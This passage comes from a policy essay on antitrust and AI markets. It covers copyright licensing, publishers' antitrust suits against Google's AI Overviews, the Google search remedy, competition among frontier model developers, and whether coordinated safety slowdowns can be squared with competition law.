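The Anthropic settlement is the clearest example of creators getting paid. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that it was approved in July 2026 and pays roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. But Anthropic paid for downloading pirated copies, not for the right to train on books in future. Under the judge's ruling, it could buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on that. An author's share of a single sale is far less than what Kanter would call proper compensation, and competition from other AI companies would not increase it.

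AI companies have nevertheless signed licenses. Barnett lists OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press, the publishers Axel Springer and News Corp, and the discussion site Reddit, among others. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses work on behalf of many owners, announced a collective license for AI training in March 2025. Barnett suggests that fear of losing in court may have persuaded some developers to pay. Competition may also have played a part, since a company might want reliable access to fresh news or conversation that its rivals already have. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. The deals also don't guarantee that the money reaches the people who did the work. Reddit, for example, receives the payments for posts its users wrote.

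### Publishers' complaints against Google

The dispute closest to Kanter's theory is over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. Publishers say they have to let Google use their articles in the summaries because they cannot risk disappearing from Google Search. They also say the summaries give readers less reason to visit their sites. Google replies that it sends websites "billions of clicks" every day and that the summaries help people discover sites, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

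American publishers have so far lost. On 20 March 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, dismissed a suit against the company by Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. He held that they did not take part in the search market they accused Google of restraining, and that they had sued too late, according to *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The publishers had also accused Google of tying, or making customers take one product to get another. *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they failed to establish that Google's search and AI were separate products.

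The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google on a different theory, reciprocal dealing. They argued that Google would send them readers only if they supplied content for its AI, and that in a competitive market Google would have to pay for that content. Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. He found that the publishers had only an expectation of traffic, which "is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). He was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but thought the problem might be one for Congress or regulators (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

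These rulings are a setback for Kanter's argument. Google had a proven monopoly in search and was using publishers' work without paying for it, yet the publishers got no remedy under antitrust law. They can appeal, and a government case built on different evidence might do better. Meanwhile, Google is testing payments to publishers whose work contributes significantly to some of its AI answers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*), but Google decides how far to take that experiment.

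European publishers may have a better chance. EU competition law expressly forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair purchase prices, so it is closer than American law to Kanter's demand for proper compensation. The European Commission is investigating Google's use of publishers' content, and in September 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use a new option to keep their work out of Google's AI search features (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). In October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France that July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

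*French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French press association had already asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for the summaries. The authority has intervened in a similar dispute before. France gave news publishers a new right over online use of their articles in 2019, and when Google declined to pay for it, the authority ordered it in 2020 to negotiate in good faith. The next year, it fined Google €500 million for failing to do so. The publishers had a right to sell, and a competition authority made the dominant buyer bargain over it, which is about as close as any government has come to the combination Kanter described at Stanford.

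## The case against early enforcement and what has happened in AI markets

Some of Kanter's critics think enforcers should wait until an AI company has demonstrably harmed competition. Others share his worry about concentrated power but think antitrust cases move too slowly to help, so they want regulation as well.

### The argument for waiting

Barnett, the law professor who favors stronger copyright, compares early action against AI companies to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He thinks enforcers rely too heavily on monopoly leverage, the theory that a company dominant in one market can use its position to take over a neighboring one. Microsoft, for example, might use its cloud business to take over the market for foundation models. Economists and American courts generally accept the theory only in particular circumstances,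 and Barnett doubts that they exist in AI.

He sees the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as a sensible division of labor. The cloud company contributes money and computers, and the developer contributes expertise. Developers typically work with more than one cloud company, which makes it harder for any of them to shut out competitors.

Barnett also points out that technology companies can lose their lead suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived in 2007 and 2008. But Apple and Google have controlled smartphone software for most of the years since, so a market can change leaders and still end up closed to new competitors.

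The International Center for Law and Economics worries that if enforcers discourage large technology companies from funding AI start-ups, they may remove some of the competition that today's leading developers face. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told regulators in April 2024 to "be careful not to fight the last war", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). Google has an obvious interest in that advice, but the Justice Department did sue the company over search in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, as noted in *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google.

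The critics' best evidence comes from Kanter's own Division. In late 2024, the Division asked the court in the search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, one of those companies, objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025, after Kanter had left, the Division dropped the demand because of the risk of unintended consequences and asked only for notice of Google's AI investments. Anthropic was protecting its own funding, so its objection doesn't prove that the public benefits when Google owns part of a competitor. But the Division had proposed a drastic remedy without knowing enough about its effects, which is what Barnett fears.

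Kanter could reply that he wants to protect competition that exists today, and that he wanted enforcers to apply existing law rather than invent new offenses. That is a fair answer to the film comparison. Congress has let courts block mergers on the basis of forecasts since 1914, and by Barnett's account the investigations of AI partnerships had either stopped early or were possibly still under way at the end of 2025. The reply is a weaker answer to the worry about mistakes, because an investigation can discourage a useful deal even if no judge ever rules.

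### The argument for regulation

In Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, who led the Antitrust Division under President Obama, argue that antitrust enforcement comes too late. The Google search case took almost four years to reach a ruling that Google had broken the law and another year to reach a remedy. They expected appeals to last until 2027 or 2028. Federal judges also get little practice with antitrust cases, which made up less than half of one percent of civil filings in each of the five years that one study covered.

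Wheeler and Baer also object that a court decides only whether one company broke the law in the past. They want rules that apply to all the dominant AI companies and guarantee fair access to data and computing power. They say these rules need not resemble the detailed regulation of electric utilities, because a regulator could set expectations for competition and let companies decide how to meet them. A year later, in *Too little, too late*, they argued that after-the-fact enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets.

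Kanter would reply that a break-up avoids long supervision by changing a company's incentives. But judges have refused to order one. The Justice Department and the FTC have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. If courts will order only limits on conduct, somebody has to monitor compliance for years, and Kanter's preference for enforcement over regulation loses much of its practical appeal.

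Fast-moving markets are hard for regulators as well as judges, which is a problem for Wheeler and Baer. They say that nobody can foresee how competition in AI will develop, but a regulator writing rules in advance would have to try. In 2023, a regulator drafting an access rule might have focused on training data and not foreseen how much computing power companies would later need to run their models. Howell (2026), in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation*, warns that rules written in advance may increase competition in the short term but reduce innovation in the long term.

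### Whether AI is settling around a few companies

Competition at the frontier is close. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Google also has a model near the top.

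Prices have fallen quickly too. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year, so a business that needs only the performance of last year's models can get it for a fraction of last year's price. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. They limit what an American company can charge for all but its newest models.

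All this counts against any forecast that one company would quickly dominate AI. It counts less against Kanter, who never said when competition would decline. Falling prices also don't make it easier to become a leader. A start-up can now offer, at low cost, a model that would have been impressive a year ago, but it needs far more computing power to train one that beats Anthropic's or OpenAI's than those companies needed a few years ago.

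Computing power comes from the most concentrated part of the industry. Barnett lists some of the leading suppliers in the American market at each layer as of August 2025, and the lists get longer toward the top:

| Layer | Leading suppliers on Barnett's list | Capital invested in start-ups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips (GPUs) | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Not given |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Not given |
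| Foundation models from independent developers | Eight, including OpenAI and Anthropic | $98.7 billion |
| Image generators | Eleven or so, including Midjourney | $357 million |

Barnett notes that Nvidia faces competition from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. He also takes the $98.7 billion as a sign that the need for capital does not keep newcomers out. But the same figure could mean that it does, because only a company that can attract billions of dollars can hope to compete. Naming three chip suppliers also doesn't establish their market shares, since one could have nearly all of the market.

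The partnerships make it harder to tell how independent the newcomers are. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by FTC staff, describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received stakes in the developers or shares of their revenue, and some rights to consultation or exclusive treatment. The developers agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on the investors' cloud services. FTC staff worried that these terms could make it expensive to change clouds, leave other start-ups short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' work. They did not find that any company had broken the law.

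Some of those ties have since loosened. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in January 2025, and in October it gave up the right to match competing offers for new computing contracts. OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon the following month. This supports Barnett's view that partnerships need not trap a developer. The FTC was investigating the Microsoft partnership for part of this period, which may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI needed more computers than Microsoft could supply.

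Kanter wanted AI to have room for start-ups as well as large companies. Applications probably meet that standard today, since a small firm can choose among several strong models and switch later. Foundation models meet it only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies that overtook much larger ones, which is evidence of openness, but both needed money and computing power from companies that sell competing AI products. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power while also competing with it.

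A high cost of entry is not an antitrust violation. Enforcers would need evidence of exclusionary conduct, for example that Nvidia had punished customers for buying other chips.

### The Google search case

The Google search case is the best test of whether enforcement has affected AI, because the court found a violation and ordered changes that cover Google's AI products.

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The company had paid phone makers, browser companies and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, including roughly $20 billion to Apple in 2022. No witness at the trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were a central subject of the remedies hearing in spring 2025.

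Testimony at that hearing supports Kanter's fear that an old monopolist would try to control the next market. A Google executive said that the company had begun paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall its Gemini AI app on phones, much as it had long paid for search. An OpenAI executive said that Google had refused to let OpenAI use its search results to improve ChatGPT's answers. Neither fact proves a violation, since companies may pay for distribution and usually don't have to help their competitors.

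Mehta issued his remedy on 2 September 2025 and settled many of its details that December, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| What the government wanted | What Mehta ordered |
| --- | --- |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Possible later sale of the Android operating system | Refused |
| An end to payments for default placement | Google may still pay, but not for exclusivity; default deals can last only a year |
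| Access for competitors to Google's search data | Google must share some of it with qualified competitors |

The ban on exclusive deals also covers the Gemini app. This is probably the remedy's most direct effect on AI, because a phone maker that Google pays can still offer ChatGPT. Google can still win phone makers' business in other ways. In January 2026, Apple agreed to use Gemini technology in a new version of Siri.

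AI was also the main reason for Mehta's restraint. He wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case", and he thought it better to let the market work than to order the most severe remedies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He considered AI companies better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. There was little evidence that they were already competing with it. Brookings put Google's share of worldwide search at almost 90% in August 2025, with little change over the previous year, and chatbots at less than 1% of all website traffic.

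Mehta knew he was making a forecast. He wrote that "AI may someday fundamentally alter search, but not anytime soon" and promised to revisit the remedy if competition did not recover (Vasant, 2025, *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly*). In *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case*, MacCarthy (2025) concluded that antitrust is fundamentally limited as a way to structure markets in the public interest. Wheeler and Baer objected more sharply that Mehta was relying on AI companies to restore competition in search, while his order did very little to keep AI itself competitive.

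So far, AI has clearly had more effect on the government's case against Google than the reverse. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the government sued and nearly three years before Google faced any remedy. Kanter might say that the pending lawsuit made Google more cautious about how it treated OpenAI, just as he says the Microsoft case made Microsoft more cautious about how it treated Google. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and Google's payments to Samsung suggest its caution had limits.

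The remedy could still change, because both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to keep the finding but end Google's payments to Apple and others. State enforcers add that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026.

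Google and the DOJ are still arguing over how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google thinks enforcers are demanding measures beyond what Mehta intended. If the appeals court sided with the government, a ban on payments might help AI companies that cannot outbid Google for a place on the phone. It might also give Apple less reason to promote any competitor, because people could keep choosing Google for free.

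### Enforcement after Kanter

Gail Slater, who took over the Division in March 2025, continued the Google cases she inherited. In November 2025 the Division settled with RealPage, the rent-software company. RealPage agreed not to train its pricing models on landlords' private data less than a year old, so that the software could not easily help landlords match one another's current rents. The settlement gives modest support to Kanter's warning about algorithms, although it concerned a pricing tool and not a foundation model.

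The administration was less eager to challenge AI companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. Slater left in February 2026 after reported disputes with other Justice Department officials over mergers. In July 2026 the government was still asking the appeals court for a tougher remedy in the search case.

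The Division also kept pursuing Google over advertising technology. In a decision unsealed in September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its advertising business to competitors but refused to break it up. The department praised the order and left open whether it would appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Monopolization trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

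Pearl (2026), in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, wants national security experts to assess, before the government commits to a case, how a remedy might affect American technology's position relative to China. Kanter rejected the idea that the country needs protected champions, but the two positions are not quite opposites, because an enforcer could consult such experts and still conclude that competition makes the country stronger.

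### Competition and AI safety

Kanter assumes more competition in AI is good. Some people who worry about dangerous AI think competition may also push companies to release systems before they are safe.

Suppose two companies would both like to spend another six months testing their next models. Neither loses ground if both wait, but if only one does, the other may take its customers, investors and some of its best engineers. Each company therefore has a reason to release early, and adding more competitors makes an agreement to wait harder to reach. Kanter prefers to start with competition and then add rules for any safety problems that remain, but that order does not work well if competition is causing the problems.

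But competition can also make AI safer. Customers can leave a company whose products prove unreliable, and outside researchers can compare how different developers handle the same risk. A monopolist would be freer to wait, but it would have less to fear from disappointing its customers. The size of each effect probably depends on the danger. A business that notices its chatbot gives bad legal advice can switch to another, but switching does not protect anyone from an attack that somebody else carries out with AI.

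In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown and for an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation among competitors. He said that in as little as six months AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The Associated Press described his request as a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Law360 reported that AI companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies can warn one another about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on when to release their products.

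The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations. He argued that the regulations would keep out newcomers while the exemption would let established companies cooperate. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging". Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would also spare the leading companies the expense of racing, but companies can benefit from a request and still be responding to a real danger.

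Other enforcers were more cautious. The EU's antitrust chief said in September that competition in AI reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

American case law gives little support to companies that want to coordinate a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An AI company that agreed with its competitors to delay new models would face a similar problem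 if it argued in its defense that competition is dangerous.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Division tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the *Engineers* case and doubted that antitrust agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber did not publish the experts' names or a count of their answers, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

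Companies may face lawsuits even without a formal agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Similar speeches alone won't prove the subscribers' case, because Section 1 requires an actual agreement and executives can reach the same opinion independently. But the suit gives companies a reason to want written guidance before discussing anything that might affect their release dates.

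Lina Khan would rather have Congress act. In October 2026 she dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). A law that required safety testing before release would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary slowdown. Ferguson's worry about newcomers would remain, since a large developer can afford testing more easily than a start-up can.
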